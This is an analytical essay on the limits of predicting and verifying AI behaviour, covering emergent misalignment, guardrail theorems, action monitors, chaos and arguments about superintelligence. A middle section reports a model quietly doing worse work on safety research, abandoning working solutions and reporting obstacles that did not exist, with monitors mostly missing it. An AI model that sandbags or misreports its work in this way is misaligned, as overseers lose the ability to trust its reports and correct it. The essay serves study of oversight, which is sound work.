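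Nobody seems to have predicted this result. Before publishing, the researchers described possible experiments to other experts without revealing what they had found. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up by another group, reports that the experts' responses showed the result was highly unexpected. Evans told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted it. He called the survey small, so it can't show how many researchers would have guessed right.

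The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. One reader, commenting on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, objected that the striking figures came from hand-picked questions and that open models had shown misalignment rates of only 4 to 6 per cent. That criticism of the headline figure is fair, but the follow-up obtained rates of up to 40 per cent using bad medical, financial or sporting advice instead of code, so the effect doesn't depend on one set of examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the measured rate can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same outputs.

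The broad misbehaviour was explained only after it had been observed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to a small set of directions in the model's activations. These directions exist before the harmful training begins, and four unrelated kinds of bad training data share them. Blocking activity along them during training prevented the misbehaviour, and adding that activity to the original model produced it without further training. The first weight update already pointed towards these directions, and did so more strongly when the training examples suggested worse intentions.

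If this holds up, a developer could check training examples for the problem before using them, but only if she already knew about the problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still calls the cause of such broad generalisation an open question, because the rival explanations rest on different data, models and training methods.

This is good evidence for Landry's view that people can't foresee what training will produce, but weaker evidence that they can't predict what the finished model will do. Developers were bad at predicting the behaviour from the training data, but they could have measured it in an afternoon by asking the model a varied list of questions, since it showed up in 6 per cent of the answers.

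### Worse work on safety research

A second surprise was harder to measure. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and report obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks. It completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research, and about 16 per cent when they were described as research to make models more capable.

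A forecast based on what the tasks demand, like the one Zhou and colleagues made, would have missed this gap completely, because the tasks were matched and differed only in their stated purpose. Such a forecast predicts what a model *can* do and assumes its effort is the same on every task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so its record would have been misleading too.

A difference of six percentage points is also hard to notice. If the items were independent, a tester would need about 490 of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and she would first have to think of comparing the two descriptions. OpenAI's monitors, which look for misbehaviour while a model works, mostly missed it.

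The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so nobody can predict with much confidence which other kinds of work the next model might quietly do badly. OpenAI does have a measured rate for this kind of work and a test it can repeat on each new model.

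### Chaos and pinball

The effects of a model's outputs depend on the world as well as the model. Landry told Rutt that AI systems are "fundamentally chaotic", which would mean that small errors in estimating their starting state grow exponentially.

Suppose the error in a forecast starts at one millimetre and doubles every hour. After ten hours it is about a metre, and after twenty it is about a kilometre. Someone who can tolerate an error of a metre has ten hours of useful forecast. To get ten more, she has to measure the starting point about a thousand times more precisely. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the general formula for how long a forecast stays useful:

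T = (1/λ) ln(δ / Cε)

Here ε is the initial error, δ is the largest tolerable error, λ is the rate of growth and C is a constant. Because of the logarithm, enormous improvements in measurement extend the forecast only modestly.

Pinball is a good example. Imagine a ball bouncing without friction among three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and at least L = 5 centimetres from the next. If the ball arrives slightly to one side of its expected path, it strikes a slightly different part of the curved edge. A sideways shift of d changes the angle of the surface by at least d/R, and so changes the direction of the rebound by at least 2d/R. By the time the ball has travelled 5 centimetres to the next disc, it is off course by at least

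(2L/R) × d = 5d

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each collision. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, reaches 2.4 centimetres after twelve collisions. That is more than the radius of a disc, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit or miss the next disc.

But the averages are easy to predict. If you launch 1,000 balls with slightly different aims, roughly the same fraction of the remaining balls escapes at each collision after the first few. If a fifth stay in play after each collision, about 200 will be left after one, 40 after two and 8 after three, though nobody can predict which 8. The error in a ball's predicted position also can't exceed the size of the table, whereas in Ganguly's derivation it grows without limit.

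Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, wait for it to settle, and send it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the table where small errors grow, so they need to predict only the next second or two rather than twelve collisions. An operator can likewise let an agent work for a few steps, check the result, and then let it continue. This fails if a single step can do something irreversible.

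It isn't obvious that language models are chaotic in this sense. Rounding differences were present from the start of the answers about Feynman, yet the first 102 tokens were identical, because choosing the most probable token removes any difference too small to change the choice. In pinball, nothing removes the error between collisions. The model's runs separated only where two tokens were almost equally probable, and there they separated at once. Ganguly suggests that errors in long chains of reasoning may come from the same kind of limit, but calls this "illustrative rather than empirical".

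Ganguly also argues that no reasoning system can work out, for arbitrary chaotic environments, how far ahead it can predict. The proof is only a sketch, and its conclusion has the same weakness as the use of Rice's theorem, because it rules out only a single method that works for all environments. Weather forecasters have no such method, but they know how reliable their five-day forecasts are because they have checked thousands of them.

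### Quantum uncertainty and the speed of light

Landry counts two limits from physics among the reasons why prediction is impossible, though when he cited them on The Jim Rutt Show he remarked that the discussion was drifting some way from AI. The first is the Heisenberg uncertainty principle, under which nobody can know both the position and the momentum of an object with complete precision. The second comes from relativity, under which nothing travels faster than light, so an observer can't yet know about events whose light has not had time to arrive.

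Both limits are real, and the pinball table shows how much the first one matters. If the starting position of an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second is fixed to within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, the uncertainty principle makes its speed uncertain enough to cause an equally large error in its position by the next collision.

| Starting error | Source of the error | Collisions before the forecast fails |
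|---|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | a good launching mechanism | 4 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ metres | the width of an atom | 12 |
| 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres | the uncertainty principle | about 23 |

Even a perfect forecaster would therefore lose track of the ball after about 23 collisions, and Landry is right that more intelligence wouldn't help. But a real forecaster loses track after four, because of an error more than ten trillion times larger than the quantum one. Forecasts in business and politics usually fail for even cruder reasons. If a company misjudges how its new AI sales agent will affect profits, the likely reason is that a competitor cut its prices or customers disliked talking to a machine.

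Quantum effects have almost no influence on the model's own calculations. Engineers design chips so that each stored 0 or 1 involves enough electrons to make such effects negligible, and data centres use memory that corrects most of the errors caused by stray radiation. A developer could take the random draws for each token from a quantum device, and then nobody could predict them even in principle. The probabilities would still be known exactly, because the model calculates them before each draw, and the developer could switch back to an ordinary seed at any time.

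Quantum uncertainty could affect the detailed history of the world over long periods. Weather is chaotic, so atomic-scale differences may eventually decide whether a storm hits a particular town. If the storm cuts off a data centre, or keeps home an engineer who would have noticed a fault, it may change what an AI system there does. This rules out exact long-run predictions, which were unrealistic anyway, but it doesn't prevent forecasts of how common storms will be.

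The speed of light limits how quickly people can learn about an event and respond. Light takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, so an operator on Earth couldn't stop a robot on Mars from driving off a cliff. Between London and Sydney, light takes at least 57 milliseconds. That is long enough for automated trading systems to do a lot of damage, so a monitor for such a system should be in the same building. For most other purposes on Earth, the delay matters little compared with the quarter of a second a person takes to react, or the days a company may take to notice a problem.

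### Effects over years

Long-run forecasts about people have a poor record even when AI is not involved. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of experts' forecasts of political and economic events and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. The effects of an AI system that acts in politics or the economy are at least as hard to forecast as those events, because they depend on how voters, competitors and governments respond.

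Some quantities change slowly enough to forecast anyway. Demographers can estimate fairly well how many 30-year-olds a country will have in twenty years, because most of those people are already ten. A city that installs AI-controlled traffic lights may be able to predict that cars will still wait at junctions in 2036, and perhaps roughly how long. It will find it much harder to predict whether people will move further from work because waits are shorter.

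The usual remedy is to forecast less far ahead and more often. The city can measure traffic each month and change the lights if something looks wrong, without having predicted where everyone would live. But it has to notice an effect while it can still reverse it, and the growth of a suburb is much harder to reverse than a change to the traffic lights.

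## Can predicted behaviour be compared with what is wanted?

Landry's fourth requirement is to compare predicted outputs with a standard of what is safe or wanted. This can fail in three ways, even when the predictions are perfect. Suppose a hospital knew every reply its chatbot would give tomorrow. The staff might be unable to state the standard, beyond saying that advice should be good. They might have a clear standard, such as "never recommend a dangerous dose", but be unable to tell whether a particular reply meets it. Or a reply might look fine to everyone who checks it but do harm a week later because a patient misunderstood it.

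### Software without an answer key

Software engineers have struggled with this comparison for decades. To test a program, they need a way to tell whether its output is right, which they call a *test oracle*. Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of doing this the "test oracle problem" in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to judge each output.

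In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described a program as "non-testable" if it has no oracle, or if using the oracle is too difficult in practice. Many useful programs are like this, because people write programs to find out things they don't know. An engineer who already knew how far a new bridge would sway in a gale wouldn't need a program to calculate it.

Testers often rely on partial checks instead. The sine of 37 degrees equals the sine of 143 degrees, so if a program gives different answers, a tester who knows neither value can still tell that at least one is wrong. Barr and colleagues include this technique, *metamorphic testing*, in their survey. The hospital could ask its chatbot about a dose twice, changing only the patient's name, and check that the answer stays the same. But a chatbot that recommended the same dangerous dose both times would pass.

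Another option is to have a second program judge the outputs, as OpenAI did when it replayed old conversations and had a model grade the new replies. The judge's mistakes matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one reply in 100,000 is harmful, and the judge catches 90 per cent of harmful replies but also flags one harmless reply in 1,000. Among a million replies, it will flag about nine of the ten harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so its count will overestimate the rate of harm about a hundredfold. People can remove the false alarms by reading the flagged replies, which might take a few days, but to find the harmful reply the judge missed, they would have to search the other 999,000.

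### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has some of the best oracles. A computer can accept or reject a proof written in Lean without any information about how it was found.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a large collection of results by an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The collection had 722 papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

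Lean can check a proof against a statement written in Lean, but it can't check that this statement means the same as the one in the paper. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version stated for all "natural numbers" is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

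That slip would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally added the condition that n is both odd and even, the theorem would be true only because no such n exists, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

For about 38 of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that have Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, still nobody had checked them systematically, although Xena gives no reason to expect the checks to fail.

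Reading a statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the Lean version means, and according to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved from them.

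Even so, 5,600 lines is much less than the file's 250,000 lines of supporting code, and people can leave the rest to the computer. Similarly, when an engineer writes a program to meet a formal specification, the computer can compare the two exactly, but only a person can judge whether the specification is what the engineer wanted.

### When the answer key is wrong

Most subjects have no proof checker, so testers compare a model's answers with those of experts. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems and their solutions from theoretical physicists. The same formula can be written in many ways, so the researchers supplied values for the quantities involved and asked for numerical answers, which a program could compare.

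OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. Several of those 49 answers seemed wrong at first, but when Chandra and colleagues consulted the physicists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. The corrected solutions all agreed with Astra's. Two questions also did not fully specify their conventions, so the answer key had to allow for more than one choice.

These errors were found because the model disagreed with the experts. If it had made the same mistake as an expert, its answer would have been marked correct and nobody would have rechecked it. Errors in the answer key also limit what a test can measure. If a tenth of the key is wrong, a model that never makes a mistake will score only 90 per cent, and one that has learned to repeat the experts' errors will score higher.

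The problem Astra failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The solution involved what Chandra and colleagues call "some play on the terms in the prompt". They kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to work from imprecise data and bend the rules a little. It is debatable whether Astra failed because of its physics or because of how the prompt stated what was wanted.

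All 50 problems had definite answers, unlike most research. Somebody first has to choose a theory, ask an interesting question about it and turn the question into a calculation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026) think there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. They have begun testing whether agents can carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' first papers.

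One likely reason for the gap is that developers can train a model automatically on any problem whose solution a program can check. Whatever the reason, a forecaster shouldn't assume that a model with an excellent record in calculation will do equally well at work that a program can't check.

Some open-ended work is easy to judge, though. The reviewers easily rejected those papers, even though nobody has written down exactly what makes a paper good. People judge borderline cases much less reliably. In 2014 the organisers of a leading machine-learning conference sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of them. An auditor who relies on human judges can therefore estimate how often a model fails badly much more precisely than how often its work is slightly below standard.

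### Can a guardrail be perfect?

Companies often automate the comparison with *guardrails*, which are programs that inspect a model's outputs and block the bad ones. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, worked out when a guardrail can be perfect. They define a policy as a set of forbidden texts, and a guard as a program that takes a prompt and an output and always either blocks or passes the output. A guard is *exact* if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

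Suppose a model can produce every possible text, given the right prompt and random seed. An exact guard then provably exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every text whether the policy forbids it.

An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as an exact guard. Conversely, anyone with an exact guard can use it to decide whether a given text is forbidden. They try every combination of prompt and seed in turn until the model produces the text, which always happens eventually because the model can produce every text. They then give the guard the text and the prompt that led to it, and the guard gives the right answer. The search and the guard together are therefore an algorithm that decides the policy, so if no such algorithm exists, there can't be an exact guard either.

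Any guard for an undecidable policy must misclassify infinitely many texts. If it misclassified only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and the policy would be decidable. A guard that never lets a forbidden text through must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones. This is true even if the guard is a language model. Randomising the guard doesn't help either, because there is always some text that it misclassifies at least half the time.

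Whether this matters depends on the policy. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, because a program can search for them. A policy that forbids every false statement of arithmetic and no true ones is undecidable, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel. A policy that forbids exactly the programs that would ever perform some harmful action is also undecidable. Amer and colleagues extend the result to messages that would lead their recipient to do harm, but only for an imaginary recipient who can carry out any program exactly and has unlimited time and memory. They point out that their result is not a theorem about persuasion.

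The theorem sets no minimum for how often a guard makes mistakes, because the texts it misjudges may hardly ever come up. For any distribution of outputs, some finite list of texts covers more than 99.9 per cent of them. A guard that passes the permitted texts on this list and blocks everything else never passes a forbidden text, and it blocks a permitted one less than once in 1,000 outputs. Nobody could build this guard for a chatbot, because they would first have to sort an astronomically long list. But in principle, a longer list can bring the error rate as close to zero as anyone likes, even when the policy is undecidable.

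A low average error rate doesn't protect against people trying to get forbidden outputs. Suppose that one use in 10,000 is by an attacker, that one attack in 100 succeeds, and that each success does at least $1 million of damage. The expected loss is then at least $1 per use, however well the guard works for everyone else. For rules that depend on the meaning or effect of an output, Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "never" with a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and attacker. This would replace an impossible guarantee with a predicted rate that an auditor can test.

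Real chatbots have a maximum reply length, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, and an exact guard exists in principle. But if the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit, because such an algorithm would let anyone classify a text by building the guard for texts of that length. Ball and co-authors, in work presented at a 2026 conference, also showed under cryptographic assumptions that efficient filters may not exist even where exact ones do.

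Rules about an agent's actions can be much easier to enforce than rules about the text it writes. Suppose a company forbids an agent to transfer money, and a monitor checks each action before it happens and can block it. The monitor can enforce this rule exactly, because it only has to recognise the next action, not predict what the agent will do later. This stops working when the action is harmless in itself and the danger is in its content. If the rule forbids misleading emails, the monitor has to judge the text of each one, which is as hard for it as for any other guard.

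### Weighing one effect against another

So far the standard has mostly been a single rule. Ellen's list of limits also raises the question of how a system would weigh many kinds of effect against each other, and whose values it would use. Suppose an agent plans a hospital's operations. One timetable would shorten the average wait by a week but require nurses to work two more nights a month. Choosing between the timetables means deciding whether the shorter wait is worth the extra night shifts. Patients and nurses may well disagree about that, and more data about waiting times won't settle the disagreement.

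No weights are necessary if one option is better in every respect, but that is rare. If two timetables differ in ten independent respects, and each is equally likely to be better in any one of them, the chance that one is better in all ten is 1 in 512.

A vote may not settle the matter either. Suppose three equally large groups of people rank three timetables A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whichever timetable the hospital adopts, a majority would rather have a different one.

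Ellen compares the difficulty to the knapsack problem, an NP-complete puzzle about choosing the most valuable set of items that will fit in a bag. This isn't a good comparison, because in the puzzle every item already has a value on a single scale, whereas here people can't agree on such values. Once the values are fixed, fast methods can find a set worth within 1 per cent of the best one.

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) agrees that people's values are too vague and varied for anyone to define a single set that an AI system should match. He proposes a weaker requirement, that an agent's behaviour be "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal" for almost everyone it affects, which is about what we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals. This avoids most of the weighing, because several timetables may be acceptable even if nobody can say which is best. An auditor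 could measure acceptability by showing a random sample of the agent's decisions to a random sample of the people affected.

But "almost always" is a poor standard for rare disasters. An agent whose decisions are acceptable 999,999 times in a million would meet it, even if the remaining decision killed thousands of people. Similarly, an agent could treat 1 per cent of patients appallingly and still satisfy "almost everyone". Minai's standard needs a list of things that must never happen, even once or to one person.

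Ellen's definition of safety is close to such a list. It counts a general AI as safe if the chance that it eventually wipes out humanity stays below some acceptable limit. Ellen deliberately sets aside people's other preferences until that question is answered. People need air, water, food and a tolerable range of temperatures, and we can check each of these separately without deciding how to weigh one against another. The lack of agreed weights is therefore a serious obstacle to judging which of two AI systems would make the world better, but it adds little to Ellen's argument that nobody can keep a general AI from killing us.

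### One named disaster

People who disagree about almost everything else may agree on a short list of disasters to rule out. One example is a blackout that leaves more than ten million people without electricity. Hardly anyone would consider this acceptable, and the definition is clear enough that nobody needs an expert to tell them when it has happened. People can therefore state the standard without a full theory of value, at least for this disaster.

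Suppose an agent helps to run an electricity grid. Disconnecting customers is a specific action, so a monitor could stop the agent from disconnecting more than, say, 100,000 at once. If the agent has no other way to disconnect them, this guarantees that it can't cause a larger blackout in the most obvious way.

A monitor that can only stop actions can't make a program act, and a program's failure to act can have serious consequences. In August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, partly because alarm software in an Ohio control room had stopped working and the operators didn't realise for over an hour. A monitor would have had no action to block. Engineers can partly solve this problem with a second program that alerts the operators if it hasn't received a signal from the alarm system in the last minute.

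The limit on disconnections could also have made things worse. When a grid is overloaded, operators sometimes cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. Investigators concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the wider collapse, which cut off about 61,800 megawatts. A monitor with a strict limit might have blocked that disconnection. Amer and colleagues warn against assuming that blocking more is always the safer mistake. They also warn that enforcing a rule perfectly doesn't show that it was the right rule.

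An agent can also cause a blackout indirectly, by misinforming people. If its report underestimates tomorrow's demand, the operators may schedule too few power stations. Even if everyone agrees that a blackout must be avoided, judging the report by that standard requires a forecast of what the operators, the weather and the power stations will do. Accuracy is a more practical standard, because anyone can compare the report with actual demand a day later. This would expose an agent that is usually wrong, but not one that is accurate all year and then badly wrong on the coldest night.

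A list also covers only the disasters that someone has thought of. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as safe refrigerants because, unlike some of the gases they replaced, they were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Governments agreed to cut production in 1987. The chemists of 1930 lacked a forecast of this harm more than a standard for judging it, since people already knew that more skin cancer would be bad.

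## Is a more intelligent system harder to predict?

The obstacles to prediction described so far come mostly from the size of learned systems and the variety of situations they face. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that intelligence is itself an obstacle. He tries to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its goals.

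### Yampolskiy's proof

The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which by definition is smarter than any person.
2. She can then make the same decisions herself.
3. This makes her as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But nobody is that smart, so nobody can make such predictions.

Chess shows the appeal of this reasoning. In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could foresee all of Deep Blue's moves could have beaten Kasparov too, by playing whatever Deep Blue would have played.

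But someone can make the same decisions as a system without being as smart. A reader of the page *Vinge's Principle* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, asked whether a person could predict Deep Blue by doing its calculations on paper. In principle she could. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and had about three minutes per move, so at a minute per position she would need roughly 68,000 years to predict one move. She would get it right without being any good at chess, and a computer running a copy of the program would provide the speed she lacks.

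A predictor may also be able to see a decision taking shape. An assistant who reads a mathematician's notebook may know which theorem she will announce on Friday, though he could never have proved it. Someone who reads a model's written reasoning before it acts has a similar advantage, if that reasoning is a complete and faithful record of how the model decides.

The second step works only if the person can predict *all* the decisions. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's next move when only one move is legal, but that doesn't make him a grandmaster. The proof therefore shows only that an unaided person can't predict everything a superintelligence does as fast as it does it. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still be better than chance. He thinks there is a general limit on how good they can be, but the proof doesn't show what that limit is, so it doesn't prevent an auditor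 from estimating a rate.

Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the system and the predictor. This is often wrong when a question has one right answer. A seven-year-old asked to multiply 17 by 24 might say almost anything, but an accountant will say 408. In noughts and crosses, a player who knows the game can predict that a perfect opponent will never lose. Less intelligent systems can also be surprising if they search among options that people find hard to think about.

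Some predictions hold however intelligent the system is. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought the laws of physics could rule out some futures. For example, no chemist, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The usual objection is that people in the tenth century couldn't have predicted what people in the twentieth would be able to do. This justifies caution about subjects we understand poorly, such as what might persuade somebody to open a locked door, but it hardly affects the prediction about lead.

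### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

The writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out the exact thoughts of a character much cleverer than himself. In posts from October 2008, Yudkowsky pointed out that people may still foresee what such a character will achieve. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes this as becoming less confident about a system's exact actions and more confident about their outcome.

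Chess ratings make the point precisely. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is D points above her opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Two equal players each expect 0.5, so the result is as uncertain as it can be. A 400-point gap gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and an 800-point gap gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A spectator who can't foresee a single one of the stronger player's moves can therefore predict that she will score about 99 points in 100 games. As the gap widens, the moves become harder for the weaker player to foresee, but the result becomes easier.

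A spectator can expect Deep Blue to win without being able to predict its moves, because he knows that it chooses them for their chance of winning. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the spectator gives each a 5 per cent chance. Arbital describes a second program, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random with exactly the spectator's probabilities. His forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but he expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, it has probably found something better than he could see, whereas RandomBlue has probably blundered.

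This is a good answer to the claim that people can know nothing about a system smarter than themselves. It is less reassuring about safety, because outside chess, how a system reaches a result can matter more than the result. A company may be confident that a capable sales agent will meet its target, but not know whether it will find new customers or lie to existing ones. Yampolskiy similarly argues that most paths to a desirable result are undesirable.

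### How do we know what the system is trying to do?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that predictions of this kind presuppose knowledge of the system's goals. We know that Deep Blue is trying to win, but a learned system's goal is part of what people want to predict. They state the objection in terms of a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system prefers. They consider three views of what such a function is and argue that none lets a forecaster avoid the problem.

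On the first view, a utility function summarises behaviour. For example, saying that rabbits desire carrots means that they tend to eat them. Knowing that a system doesn't want to hurt people would then just mean knowing that it doesn't tend to hurt them, so using the goal to predict the behaviour would be circular. But this is only a problem for someone who has no record of the system's behaviour. A chess rating summarises past results, and it predicts future results well as long as the future games are similar to the past ones.

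On the second view, a utility function is something the system learns in training. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that has learned to find a red square in a labyrinth. People assume that it wants to reach the square, but when they release it and it finds some red paint, it paints the ground red. It had learned to prefer red ground, and its success in the labyrinth was consistent with both goals. A tester could discover this by giving it paint, but only if she thought to do so. The objection is right for systems like this robot, and for systems like GPT-6 Astra, since anyone who assumed that Astra was trying equally hard at every task would have overestimated its work on safety research.

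On the third view, engineers build the utility function into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that knowing a built-in function would solve the problem, but they call such functions "a technological fantasy" for the systems most likely to become generally intelligent. Developers choose the error measure that training reduces, but the finished system needn't have that measure as its goal. Deep Blue is therefore a misleading example, because its engineers wrote the criterion by which it chose moves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggested that people might predict the world after superintelligence by working out what values its creators will have. This faces the same difficulty, because it works only if the creators can give the superintelligence the values they choose.

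A forecaster can sometimes predict a system's behaviour without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables. Whoever found it could guess that it moved electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Money and computing power are likewise useful for most goals, so a forecaster might expect a capable agent to acquire them whatever its goal. That prediction is not reassuring. It also assumes that the system consistently pursues some goal, which would need evidence in the case of a particular chatbot.

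### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue for a stronger claim, that no method can predict even one particular system if that system is intelligent enough. Rice's theorem only rules out a single method that works for all programs. Their argument concerns *deliberation*, the process of making up one's mind by weighing reasons.

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
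2. If there were an algorithm for predicting whether a sufficiently intelligent system will act safely, the system could use it to predict with certainty the results of any deliberation that affects safety.
3. Therefore there is no such algorithm.

They offer the first premise as an intuition. A decision depends on weighing reasons, so nobody can know the result without doing the weighing. They don't deny that an outsider with a very detailed brain scan might predict whether a diner will choose pasta or ratatouille. But the diner would need far more computation to predict his choice from his own brain states than to make it.

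They derive the second premise from three further claims:

- the algorithm would predict the results of the deliberation that matters for safety;
- a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any mechanism that is sufficiently simpler than itself;
- the algorithm has to be simpler than the system it predicts.

The first premise is plausible if it means that a system can't predict exactly what it will decide, but predicting safety requires much less. A chess program can't predict its move until it has finished calculating, yet its programmer can be certain that the move will be legal, and the program could contain a proof of this. If safety is like legality, someone can predict that a decision will be safe without knowing what it will be.

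The weakest claim is that the predictor must be simpler than the system. A predictor can have more code than the system and need more computation. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a more complex predictor might itself be intelligent, and so need a predictor of its own. They dismiss a "stupid but complex" predictor as purely stipulative. But such predictors already exist for small networks. A verifier may spend many seconds checking a collision-avoidance network that gives its advice in a tiny fraction of a second, yet the verifier couldn't advise a pilot. Nobody has a verifier like this for a large language model.

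If predictors can require far more computing power than the agent has, it is also doubtful that the agent could use one. An agent that steals a program needing a thousand times its own computing power still can't run it in time. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider designing systems that can't use their own predictors, but they call this ad hoc and don't see how to do it. No special design is necessary if the predictor needs more computing power than the agent has.

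Even an agent that can consult predictions of its own behaviour needn't contradict them. Suppose it learns of a prediction that it will make a safe decision about tomorrow's work. It still has to decide what to do, and the prediction will be correct unless the agent reacts by choosing something unsafe.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that their argument doesn't apply to probabilistic predictions. People often predict their own decisions with high confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. But Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that, with stakes this high, a probabilistic prediction should have a provable margin of error, and that no reliable method provides one. Hoeffding's inequality does provide one for inputs drawn from a stated distribution, but not for new kinds of input. They also argue from the good regulator theorem that anything able to control an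 AI would need the same structure as the AI, and so would be just as dangerous. The theorem doesn't support this, because what Conant and Ashby call a "model" can be as simple as a thermostat's two rules.

### Can deciders predict themselves?

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, states the intuition about self-prediction mathematically. He considers deciders that must answer yes or no within a time limit. If a forecasting program finishes within that limit, someone could build a decider that runs the program on itself and gives the opposite answer, as CONTRARY does in the halting problem. Any method that is right about every decider must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider does.

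Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, concludes that predicting a decision takes at least as much effort as making it. The theorem doesn't support this, because it applies to general methods and only to some decisions. Lloyd also gives a counterexample. For years he and his wife had lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu at length and felt that he might order anything. He always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife always knew he would, because she relied on his past orders and didn't have to repeat his deliberation.

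Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, conjecture that exact prediction usually requires something close to a copy of the system being predicted, however much time the predictor has. They describe a cook, John, who some mornings remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Scientists scan John and his apartment overnight, and a computer locked in a safe calculates what he will make. Krumm and Müller suspect that the computer usually can't get the right answer without containing some counterpart of John's memory of his wife, but they haven't proved it.

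If they are right, a machine that exactly predicted a dangerous AI would usually contain something very like that AI. This would partly support Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's worry that a predictor may itself need a predictor. But the conjecture is about machines that can reproduce every output of every program, and predicting only whether John will cook breakfast at all requires far less than that.

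Philosophers disagree about whether people can assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating. According to *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think they can't, while James Joyce and Alan Hájek think they can. A related idea, which goes back to Kant, is that predicting and deciding belong to separate standpoints, so mixing them is a kind of bad faith. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues against this separation, and *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that people can legitimately use predictions about themselves when deliberating. For instance, a man who expects to overspend at a casino may sensibly leave his bank card at home.

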